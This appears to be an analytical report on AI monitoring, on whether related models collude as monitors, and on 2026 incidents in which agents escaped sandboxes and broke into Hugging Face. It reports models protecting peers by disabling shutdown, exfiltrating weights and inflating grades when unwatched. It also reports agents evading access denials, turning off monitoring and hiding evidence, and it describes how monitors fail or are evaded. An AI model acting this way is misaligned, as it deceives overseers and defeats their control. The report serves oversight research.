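*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises a long-standing worry in AI safety that a misaligned model might not report an action as malicious if it infers that another copy of itself took the action and that the transcript is not a test. This requires that the monitor and the agent share a goal, that the monitor recognise the agent, that the two coordinate without exchanging messages, and that nobody else be in a position to notice.

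Two copies of a model have the same weights, so if training accidentally gave the agent a goal, the monitor has it too. But sharing a goal doesn't necessarily make them cooperate. If each copy mainly aims to complete its own task, the agent will try to make the upload succeed and the monitor will try to catch it.

There is some evidence that models can act to protect other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another AI but never asked it to protect that AI. All eight protected it anyway, using methods that included introducing errors into their answers, disabling shutdown processes and exfiltrating weights. The rate of this behavior reached 99% in the most extreme case, and protection was stronger when the other AI had been cooperative.

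Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes the part of this research closest to monitoring. Models that graded a peer's work sometimes inflated its scores to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. In some cases, a model inflated the scores only when it thought people weren't watching. This behavior is expected from strict collusion, and leniency or a blind spot would not explain it well.

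The setting favoured collusion, though, because the graders knew about their history with the peer and what a low score would do to it. A transcript monitor needs neither piece of information, so it seems wise to leave both out of its instructions. Using another company's model may not be enough by itself, since the graders' protection of the peer depended partly on how cooperative it had been, and an unrelated model could respond to that too.

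METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also found that during July's break-in at Hugging Face, some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help other agents cheat. But the agents recruiting helpers often approached those with little budget left. At least one recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose, so the helpers may have given up little.

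Recognition is probably an easier condition to meet. GPT-4 could already recognise its own writing in 2024, and a monitor could guess that its developer uses the same model as both monitor and agent. But recognising a related model does not necessarily lead a monitor to favour it. Khullar and colleagues gave models identical pieces of insecure code and varied only the stated author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named that model or another as the author.

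The agent and the monitor usually can't make a plan together. The agents in the July incident sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and their coordination still sometimes turned into conflict. But letting a transcript pass is much simpler than planning a break-in. The monitor only has to give a low score, and an agent might predict whether it will by considering what it would do as the monitor.

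Staged attempts make it risky for a monitor to let related models pass. Suppose one transcript in a million contains a real attempt, and the company adds 100 staged attempts per million transcripts. If the monitor can't tell them apart, any attempt it sees has about a 99% chance of being staged. A monitor that lets related models pass will therefore fail tests far more often than it helps a real agent. This protection disappears if the staged transcripts look artificial, because the monitor can then flag them and ignore the real attempts.

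The last condition is that nobody else notices. A network log, a person or an unrelated model could expose the agent. These checks are weaker if the same model also runs the second filter and writes the summaries that people read, because one colluding model would then control what reaches them.

### Models judging their own work

Evidence of leniency predates the current generation of agents. According to Khullar and colleagues, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found a link between GPT-4's ability to recognise its own text and its preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues attributed such preferences to familiarity, since models tend to rate predictable text more highly and find their own output predictable. In 2025, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour text from other models in the same family.

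A stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed only how it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT.

In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and then rated how likely the fixes were to be correct. The software's own tests showed which fixes worked. When a model saw its fix in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model was asked in a follow-up message, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. Rating in the same conversation raised the scores mainly for fixes that didn't work, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

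The effect also appeared in safety judgements. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction when the code appeared as their own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large drops in the rating were five to ten times as common as large rises. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently reduce the bias in a test on harmful code.

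A developer could easily overlook this problem because monitor tests often use a fixed set of transcripts from other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated fixes that GPT-5 had written, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A test using only those fixes would not have detected that the monitor performs worse on its own work.

To remedy this bias, the developer should copy the transcript into a new conversation and ask for a verdict there, which is how most monitors in this field already work. Asking the agent a follow-up question takes less compute, because the computer can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation, but Khullar and colleagues think it probably makes the monitoring worse. They did not test long agent runs, so the size of the bias in those runs is unknown.

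Khullar and colleagues call these failures "collusion-like" because the result resembles collusion, although the models probably weren't scheming. If a company finds that its monitor judges the monitor's own work leniently, it should therefore check how it presents the transcript before concluding that the monitor is deliberately protecting the agent.

### Errors that models share

Reviewing the transcript in a new conversation doesn't help if the monitor can't recognize what is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly on the smaller leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing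 among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. Sharing a base architecture added almost 8 points on the larger leaderboard.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the researchers' regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 13 points more of their shared errors than two average models do, about six times the effect of coming from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points, somewhat less than coming from the same company does. Kim and colleagues also discuss research from the same year by Goel and colleagues, which found that more capable models make more similar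 mistakes. Another company's best model may therefore be a less independent monitor than its separate origin suggests.

Shared errors can make a judge model appear to favour other models even when it doesn't. If the judge gets a question wrong, it marks other models correct for giving the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture. In transcript review, an agent might upload data to a storage address that it misidentifies as its employer's, and a related monitor might accept the upload because it makes the same mistake.

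These percentages describe quiz answers and don't show how often two monitors miss the same attempt. Two models can give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, but rarely be wrong on the same question. To measure how many attempts both monitors miss, a developer has to run them on the same staged attempts.

### What happened when agents monitored themselves

Hollinsworth and colleagues also had each of their three largest agents monitor its own runs. Like the other text monitors, each self-monitor read the transcript in a separate conversation, without the agent's reasoning, so this setup should avoid most of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. Because the agents were following instructions to do the side tasks, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would collude with itself over a goal of its own.

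On the BashArena runs, using a model to monitor itself sometimes worked better than using the unrelated Claude Haiku 5.5 as the monitor. The table shows the share of steps each monitor flagged after a side task had begun.

| Agent | Self-monitor at 1% false positives | Haiku at 1% false positives | Self-monitor AUROC | Haiku AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42% | 35% | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | No usable threshold | 51% | 0.866 | 0.967 |
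| Kimi K3 | 76% | 48% | 0.978 | 0.967 |

Nemotron's figure is missing because the model gave the maximum suspicion score to 1.03% of the harmless steps, only just over the 1% limit. Its low AUROC is better evidence than the missing figure that it was a poor monitor of itself.

Results on the SHADE-Arena runs were also mixed. At a 1% false-positive rate, Qwen flagged 30% of its own relevant steps and Nemotron flagged 22%. At 5%, Nemotron flagged 65% of its own and Haiku flagged 89%. But the self-monitors had a practical advantage over the commercial models because they never refused to score a step. At 5%, Qwen flagged 71% of its own steps, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 5.5, even with Opus's frequent refusals counted as alarms.

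Self-monitors were therefore not always worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being related, because the monitors also differ in ability. Kimi K3 may have caught more of its own misconduct than Haiku did because it is a better monitor, and it might have done even better on an unrelated agent that was equally hard to monitor.

Researchers could isolate the effect by having each model monitor both itself and the other. Suppose model A catches 60% of its own attempts and 75% of model B's, while B catches 65% of its own and 70% of A's. The models catch an average of 62.5% of their own attempts and 72.5% of each other's. Each monitor and each agent appears once in each average, so differences in monitor strength and agent difficulty roughly cancel. The ten-point gap is therefore an estimate of the drop in detection when a model monitors itself. The paraphrasing and new-conversation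 tests could then show how much of that drop came from leniency.

### When two monitors miss the same attempt

A company can run a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 20% of attempts and their misses are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). When the misses are correlated, and each monitor misses a share *m* of attempts, the formula is:

joint miss rate = *m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

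Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two monitors' misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. If each monitor misses 20% of attempts (*m* = 0.2) and *ρ* = 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, of attempts. The second monitor then catches 32% of the attempts that the first one misses, compared with 80% if their misses were independent.

A weaker monitor can therefore be the better choice for the second monitor. Suppose it misses 35% of attempts, but its misses correlate at only 0.1 with the first monitor's. Together they miss about 8.9% of attempts, fewer than the two strong but closely correlated monitors. At that correlation, the weaker monitor could miss up to 58% of attempts on its own before the pair did worse than the strong pair.

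False alarms reduce this advantage somewhat. If the company reviews everything that either monitor flags, two independent monitors with false-positive rates of 1% produce about 19,900 false alarms per million harmless transcripts. A pair with the same rates but an error correlation of 0.6 produces about 14,000, because the two monitors often flag the same harmless transcripts. A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds so that both pairs produce the same number of alarms.

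The correlation of 0.6 is only an example. No published figure seems to exist for related monitors on attempts at self-replication, and the correlation probably varies by type of attempt. It could be close to 1, even for unrelated models, when the transcript lacks the information needed to detect the attempt. If related monitors collude only on real attempts, tests with staged attempts won't reveal the true correlation.

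### An investigator that took part in the incident

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of people relying on a related monitor. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits to run it.

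METR estimated that about 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model known as HPIM. OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained HPIM, so it is unclear how closely the two models are related.

The Sol analysts, which often directed large trees of subagents, looked for patterns and selected passages for people to read. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's staff checked what they could, but the messages and reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context and the analysts' reports were often hard to follow, so the staff had to defer to Sol on many points.

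Some of Sol's errors had no obvious connection to protecting other agents. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The staff took some time to notice.

METR also found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocuous description. The Sol analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the behaviour, and it replied that the first may have overstated the concern. It reasoned that the agent had approval from other agents on the message board, and might have believed it had the repository owner's approval too.

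METR did not see either analyst clearly lying in that case and had no specific evidence that they had deliberately understated the deception. It noticed no lies from Sol elsewhere but was not confident that it would have detected them. It thought collusion was a real possibility because Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents during the incident, and reading about that cooperation might have brought the idea of colluding to mind.

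The evidence fits leniency better than deliberate protection. METR worried that Sol's summaries made the agents seem more honest, more impressive and better coordinated than they were. An analyst trying to protect the agents would have little reason to exaggerate how impressive or well coordinated they were. Sol may adopt the outlook of whatever it reads at length, in which case an unrelated model might do the same. Testing this would require running models from several companies on the same transcripts and comparing their accounts with those of people who had read the originals.

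Rewording the instructions improved the results somewhat. METR still thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but said that an investigation on this scale could not have been done in the time available without AI. This makes the summaries a particular concern, because a monitor that raises an alert but describes the behaviour too charitably can lead a busy reviewer to close the case.

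### Trust or strength

A weaker, more trusted monitor lowers the risk of collusion but generally catches less. Suppose a strong related monitor misses 20% of attempts when it is honest and all of them when it colludes, while a trusted monitor misses 40%. If *q* is the chance that the strong monitor colludes, the two are equally good when:

0.2(1 − *q*) + *q* = 0.4

This gives *q* = 0.25, so the strong monitor catches more on average as long as the chance of collusion is below 25%. The higher the trusted monitor's miss rate, the more collusion risk a company should accept before switching to it.

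The chance that a related monitor colludes with the agent depends on the kind of attempt. The monitor has little reason to protect an agent that uploads weights because the disk is full. It might have a much stronger reason if the agent is trying to escape its developer's control and training gave both models that aim. The average chance of collusion could therefore be low even if the chance is high in the cases that matter most.

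Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at OpenAI, agrees that collusion is a concern and that the company needs to measure it. But he thinks it makes sense for now to rely mainly on the strongest models, partly because the misalignment OpenAI mostly sees is a fixation on completing the task or appearing to complete it. He also says that OpenAI reviews each run several times with different monitors, including older models, and should continue to do so.

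His argument is fairly persuasive for ordinary overeagerness, since a monitor fixated on its own task should try to catch misconduct. A monitor fixated on appearing to complete the task is less reassuring, because it might produce a careful-sounding review without doing the work.

Critics object that companies need monitors because they don't fully trust their models, and that a scheming model could decline to report its copies. Some readers raised the same objection to METR's use of Sol. One thought using Sol might be acceptable today but would fail completely if the models were scheming and cooperating. Williams's argument relies on the misconduct OpenAI has seen so far, and a colluding monitor would hide the most worrying cases.

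Adding older models partly answers this objection. If the strong monitor misses 20% of attempts, an older one misses 35%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both miss about 9% of attempts when neither colludes. If the strong monitor colludes and the older one doesn't, the pair misses 35%. Two copies of the strong monitor would miss everything if both colluded.

Older models aren't always cheap to run as monitors, and the small, cheap versions of a new model are not a good substitute. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation), which might pass on the larger model's misaligned aims. An older model from the same company could also share some of its successor's training data and blind spots. Another company's model would probably be more independent, but using it could mean sending confidential transcripts outside the company.

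Williams and his critics also disagree about how much testing the current arrangement needs. One critic pointed out that matching the problems employees report is a low bar, and asked how the monitors perform against deliberate attempts to evade them. Williams replied that a model would first have to plan such an attempt, and that OpenAI's monitors should catch the planning as long as its models' reasoning remains readable and hard for the models to control. He still called stress-testing the monitors a high priority. His argument assumes that the monitor will report the planning it reads, so it applies better to an agent acting alone than to one whose monitor is colluding with it.

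## What monitoring inside AI companies has reported

OpenAI and Anthropic both run monitors on the agents their own employees use, and both have published results from this real work, at a scale that controlled experiments can't match. But nobody knows how many real attempts the work contains, so the companies can only estimate how many their monitors missed.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

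In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that had been running on its internal coding agents for five months. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking and read each conversation in full, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor reviewed conversations within 30 minutes of their end, rated their severity and sent suspicious ones to staff. OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

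OpenAI's system reviewed tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level, which the company reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. If the total was 20 million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 transcripts. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the rate of alerts for real misbehaviour was lower.

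OpenAI's Marcus Williams reported that the company's monitoring had found, among other things, agents that had tried to upload files to the public internet and agents that had called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions. These behaviors are closely related to self-exfiltration and rogue deployment. In another case, an agent that got an "access denied" error tried several ways around it, some of them disguised, before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior. Rewriting the instructions made such incidents rarer but did not eliminate them.

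The absence of top-level alerts would be strong evidence that serious attempts are rare if the monitor's detection rate were known. If the monitor caught 50% of serious attempts, finding none in 20 million transcripts would put the upper bound at three per ten million transcripts, by the rule of three. But OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real work. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says this test was easier than real work in several respects.

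OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. Tarre doesn't give the number of reports. If there were 30, the monitor's miss rate could still be as high as 10%, and that bound would apply only to misbehaviour that employees notice.

In March, OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed only finished conversations. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said that safeguards need to work as fast as the agents do. Its monitoring of Astra can now page staff while a job is still running, although only alerts at the top severity level, P0, page the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. OpenAI also requires Auto-review, which checks certain commands before they run, for all internal use of Codex.

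### Anthropic's detection rates on staged attempts

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.5 had caught 91% of 187 subtle staged attempts, all 37 attempts in a simpler set from AISI, and 98% of 46 others. It also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited by hand to include harmful actions. Those five were probably the most realistic tests, but with so few of them, the true detection rate could be as low as about 50%.

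In April, the narrower of Anthropic's two monitors for Claude Mythos Preview caught 72% of staged single outputs. Anthropic published results for the broader monitor from before and after it changed the monitor to reason first and then give a score.

| Test | Immediate score | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Staged transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, agent without extended reasoning | 89% | 94% |
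| SHADE-Arena side tasks, agent with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Anthropic's internal test set, after 400,000 harmless tokens | 77% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 difficult cases | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard, after 200,000 harmless tokens | 68% | 63% |
| Real internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The newer monitor, which reasons before answering, had a detection rate five points higher on the second test, but it also flagged more than three times as much real traffic (last row). If attempts are very rare, a flag from it is only about a third as likely to be a real attempt as one from the older version. Some of the increase in flags may have other causes, since the two flag rates come from different periods of use. Both April monitors flagged around 1% of traffic, well above the one or two per thousand that Pistillo and colleagues give for Anthropic's most-used platform. Anthropic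 may have changed the monitors in between, or the two figures may count different things.

These detection rates apply to agents that don't know the monitor's weaknesses. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system, and the monitor caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find and exploit such weaknesses unaided, but concedes that its monitoring depends significantly on keeping them secret.

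A second stage then discards 95% of the broader monitor's flags, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. In Anthropic's test, this stage forwarded four of five staged transcripts. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such transcripts it forwards is about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the narrower monitor's second stage, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how this affects detection.

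### What Anthropic says about exfiltration

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of Mythos Preview's completions (two per million). The rate counts only detected cases and includes unauthorised transfers of any data, so it is at best a loose guide to how often the model tries to move its own weights.

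Anthropic has also become less confident that monitoring would protect against self-exfiltration, lowering its rating from "moderate" for Opus 4.6 to "weak" for Mythos Preview. It argued that the potential for major harm was low compared with most other risks it considered, even if the model escaped and kept an outside operation going. It still expected its monitoring to detect a failed first attempt, which would give it time to add protections.

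This argument works best if a model that attacks once will probably attack again. To support that assumption, Anthropic considers a model that has many opportunities to attack and the same small probability of attacking at each one. The chance that this model attacks exactly once is at most about 37%, so it is more likely to attack either never or at least twice.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts never attacking as a favourable outcome. If the model attacks at all, the chance that it attacks only once is about 58% at this rate and about 95% at a tenth of the rate. The argument is therefore fairly reassuring about a model that attacks often, but much less so about one that rarely does.

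Anthropic again argued in its August risk report that it would catch both self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is unconvinced, partly because the warning signs might look like the milder misbehaviour Anthropic already detects and tolerates. A monitor could then flag an early attempt without anyone treating it as a warning.

He also points out that Anthropic did not notice its models breaking into real websites during evaluations until it searched old transcripts in July. This is stronger evidence about coverage than about the monitor's accuracy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

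Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In those that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had used various configuration mistakes.

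### Checking an action before it runs

Anthropic has published separate miss rates for auto mode, the two-stage classifier that decides whether its coding agent, Claude Code, may carry out an action. Anthropic reported results in March, and gu-log (2026) gives them.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
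| Staged data exfiltration missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and still flags 96% of the staged exfiltration attempts that reach it. This tradeoff is good for most users, but the second stage triples the share of exfiltration attempts that auto mode misses.

Auto mode missed real overeager actions three times as often as staged exfiltration. A low miss rate on staged attempts at one kind of misbehaviour may therefore not carry over to real misbehaviour of another kind. Because the two behaviours differ, the result doesn't show that real exfiltration would be as hard to catch as overeager actions. The 17% miss rate on overeager actions is also imprecise, since it comes from only 52 examples, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* highlights this miss rate and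 notes Anthropic's warning that auto mode can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

False alarms have different consequences here than in offline review. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 actions would contain at least one mistaken block if errors were independent. That would be far too many for people to investigate, but most wouldn't need it because Claude usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user.

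Apollo Research later tested auto mode by inserting staged attacks, including data exfiltration, into real coding transcripts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the company strengthened the classifier. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come only from memorising the examples Apollo shared. The 7% covers several kinds of attack, so it can't be compared directly with March's 5.7% for exfiltration alone.

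Anthropic strengthened the classifier mostly by giving it more context. The classifier now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because an upload to an approved backup can otherwise look the same as one to an outsider. Anthropic also put data exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

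One of the actions blocked inside Anthropic closely resembles the example of the agent that uploads a checkpoint because the disk is full. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when this failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do. A monitor that read the transcript afterwards might also have caught this, but the report would already have been public.

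Anthropic also compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests, the rate was about 5%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, but the result is direct evidence that long streams of harmless requests make people less careful.

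### What outsiders still cannot work out

GovAI argues that the published figures aren't enough for outsiders to judge how well offline monitoring works. Anthropic's detection rates mostly cover only the first flag, and OpenAI's success in matching employees' reports is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI recommends five measures, which the two companies have met to different degrees.

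| What GovAI recommends | OpenAI's March disclosure | Anthropic's 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored in each type of deployment | One figure, for internal coding | Sampling rates for several types of traffic |
| Report the share of staged attempts that reach human review | No figure | Four of five, in one test |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No figure | No figure |
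| Report the time between an attempt and its detection | Automated review within 30 minutes of the end of a conversation | Manual review almost always within a week |
| Make staged attempts resemble real ones | A sabotage test easier than real work | Mostly artificial transcripts, plus a few edited real ones |

The third measure may be the most neglected. Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. They were reviewing environments rather than agent transcripts, but the same mistake with transcripts would cause reviewers to miss a real attempt at self-replication or exfiltration even when every automated stage had worked.

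The times in the fourth row can understate how long detection takes. If an agent starts uploading weights in the first ten minutes of a six-hour session, a monitor that reviews the transcript within 30 minutes of the session's end may raise its alert more than six hours after the upload began. Companies could report the time from the harmful step to the first human response, which would include the rest of the session and any wait for a reviewer.

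Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed much less. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies GovAI knows of that have published information about their offline monitoring. Google and Meta gave METR non-public information for its assessment of early 2026, so they may have monitoring that they haven't described publicly. But the public has no detection rates or alert counts from them to compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

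### Why the coverage figures don't match

OpenAI's figure of 99.9% coverage would still leave out 20,000 of 20 million transcripts. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research gave a lower estimate in October: OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of what its internal agents did when they ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model.

Both figures could be right, because the first covers internal coding and the second covers all agent traffic from the stronger models. If coding made up 80% of a company's agent traffic, monitoring 99.9% of the coding traffic and nothing else would cover about 80% of the total. The dates differ too. The outside estimate describes the system on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while the researchers worked, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Traffic eligible for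 monitoring may also go unread if the company reviews only a sample.

The outside estimate is more independent than OpenAI's own, but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary of a 61-page report. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the researchers were not free to disclose what it removed.

Anthropic's figures use still other units. In February, its monitor checked at least 10% of code edits and shell commands for more than 90% of employees. By August, the broader monitor read about half of the tokens from agent tools at some point, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The choice of unit can greatly change the coverage figure. For example, a company that monitors nine transcripts of 1,000 tokens each but misses one of 91,000 has covered 90% of its transcripts but only 9% of its tokens.

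An average can also hide the least monitored work. Anthropic's broader monitor sampled 25% of impactful actions from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If each call had an independent 0.2% chance of selection, a run with 100 calls would have about an 18% chance of being sampled, and a run would need nearly 350 calls to have an even chance. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

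Coverage figures are most misleading when agents can affect what gets monitored. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had turned off monitoring during ordinary engineering work. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review to block such attempts. It also plans to require a safety case, an evidence-based argument that monitoring is adequate, for every category of work its agents launch. Work that doesn't meet this requirement would be terminated automatically.

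OpenAI described two episodes and rated neither as P0, the highest alert level. A company can therefore report no alerts at that level while agents are weakening its oversight. To interpret a count of zero, outsiders need to know which actions would qualify as P0 and how many transcripts the monitor read.

### Fewer alerts could mean better hiding

Suppose OpenAI's monitor raises 250 moderate alerts over the next five months instead of 1,000, from the same amount of work. This could happen because its agents misbehaved a quarter as often, or because they misbehaved just as often and the monitor's detection rate fell from 80% to 20%. Fewer deliberate tests by staff would also lower the count.

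METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and that the misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI shared already involved concealment, including attempts by the model to have another instance hide evidence.

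Detecting bad behaviour offers only limited reassurance, because a monitor that catches clumsy misconduct may still miss careful misconduct by the same model. But METR is right that a falling count of detected incidents is hard to interpret by itself, and it says that testing a model before release can't settle the question. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Regular tests with staged attempts would help if each new model produced the attempts. A monitor could keep catching 95% of an old set of transcripts while missing most attempts by a newer agent that explains its actions more plausibly. Companies could also compare the monitor's alerts with incidents that employees and security logs reveal independently. If alerts fell by three-quarters while those sources kept finding as many incidents as before, the monitor would probably be missing more.

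## Incidents in 2026 and what noticed them

Incidents discovered by other means can reveal what a monitor missed. Several such incidents became public in 2026. In two of them, the Hugging Face break-in and a case during training at Alibaba, agents escaped the environments their developers meant to keep them in. None of the published accounts describes an AI copying its own weights.

### From a test to Hugging Face

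In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But their sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages, and agents stuck on their tasks found they could leave one another messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board, according to METR, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

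The agents also exploited flaws in the package server to reach the internet early on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent first obtained internal secrets from a Hugging Face server. By 13 July, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

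The agents also left a small program on those servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. The program gave them a foothold, but it contained no AI model, so leaving it there was not self-replication. The episode only partly fits METR's idea of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents and they ran on its own machines.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had four chances to notice, and only the last led it to shut the tests down.

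| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled July's first alert did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network | Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but let the run continue |
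| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's collapse under the agents' activity | Staff rebuilt the server, which erased the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests linked to the package server's accounts | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. In the June case, responders had found the message board but failed to act because they judged that the run could continue. Human recognition was the weak point in end-to-end detection.

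The 19 July alert came more than eight days after the first secrets leaked from Hugging Face, and it concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems. Between the alert and the start of the shutdown, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of one of the underlying machines.

On 20 July, OpenAI connected the two attacks. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

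Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through its security telemetry, the records that its servers and networks produce, and a combination of signals in that telemetry revealed the intrusion. An AI therefore helped raise the first alarm, but it was analyzing the victim's logs rather than the agents' transcripts.

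The disclosure doesn't give the time of that first alarm. The secrets leaked early on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, about two and a half days later. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* treats the delay as a failure of escalation, since detection had worked. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a person within minutes on any day.

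### Whether a monitor would have caught it sooner

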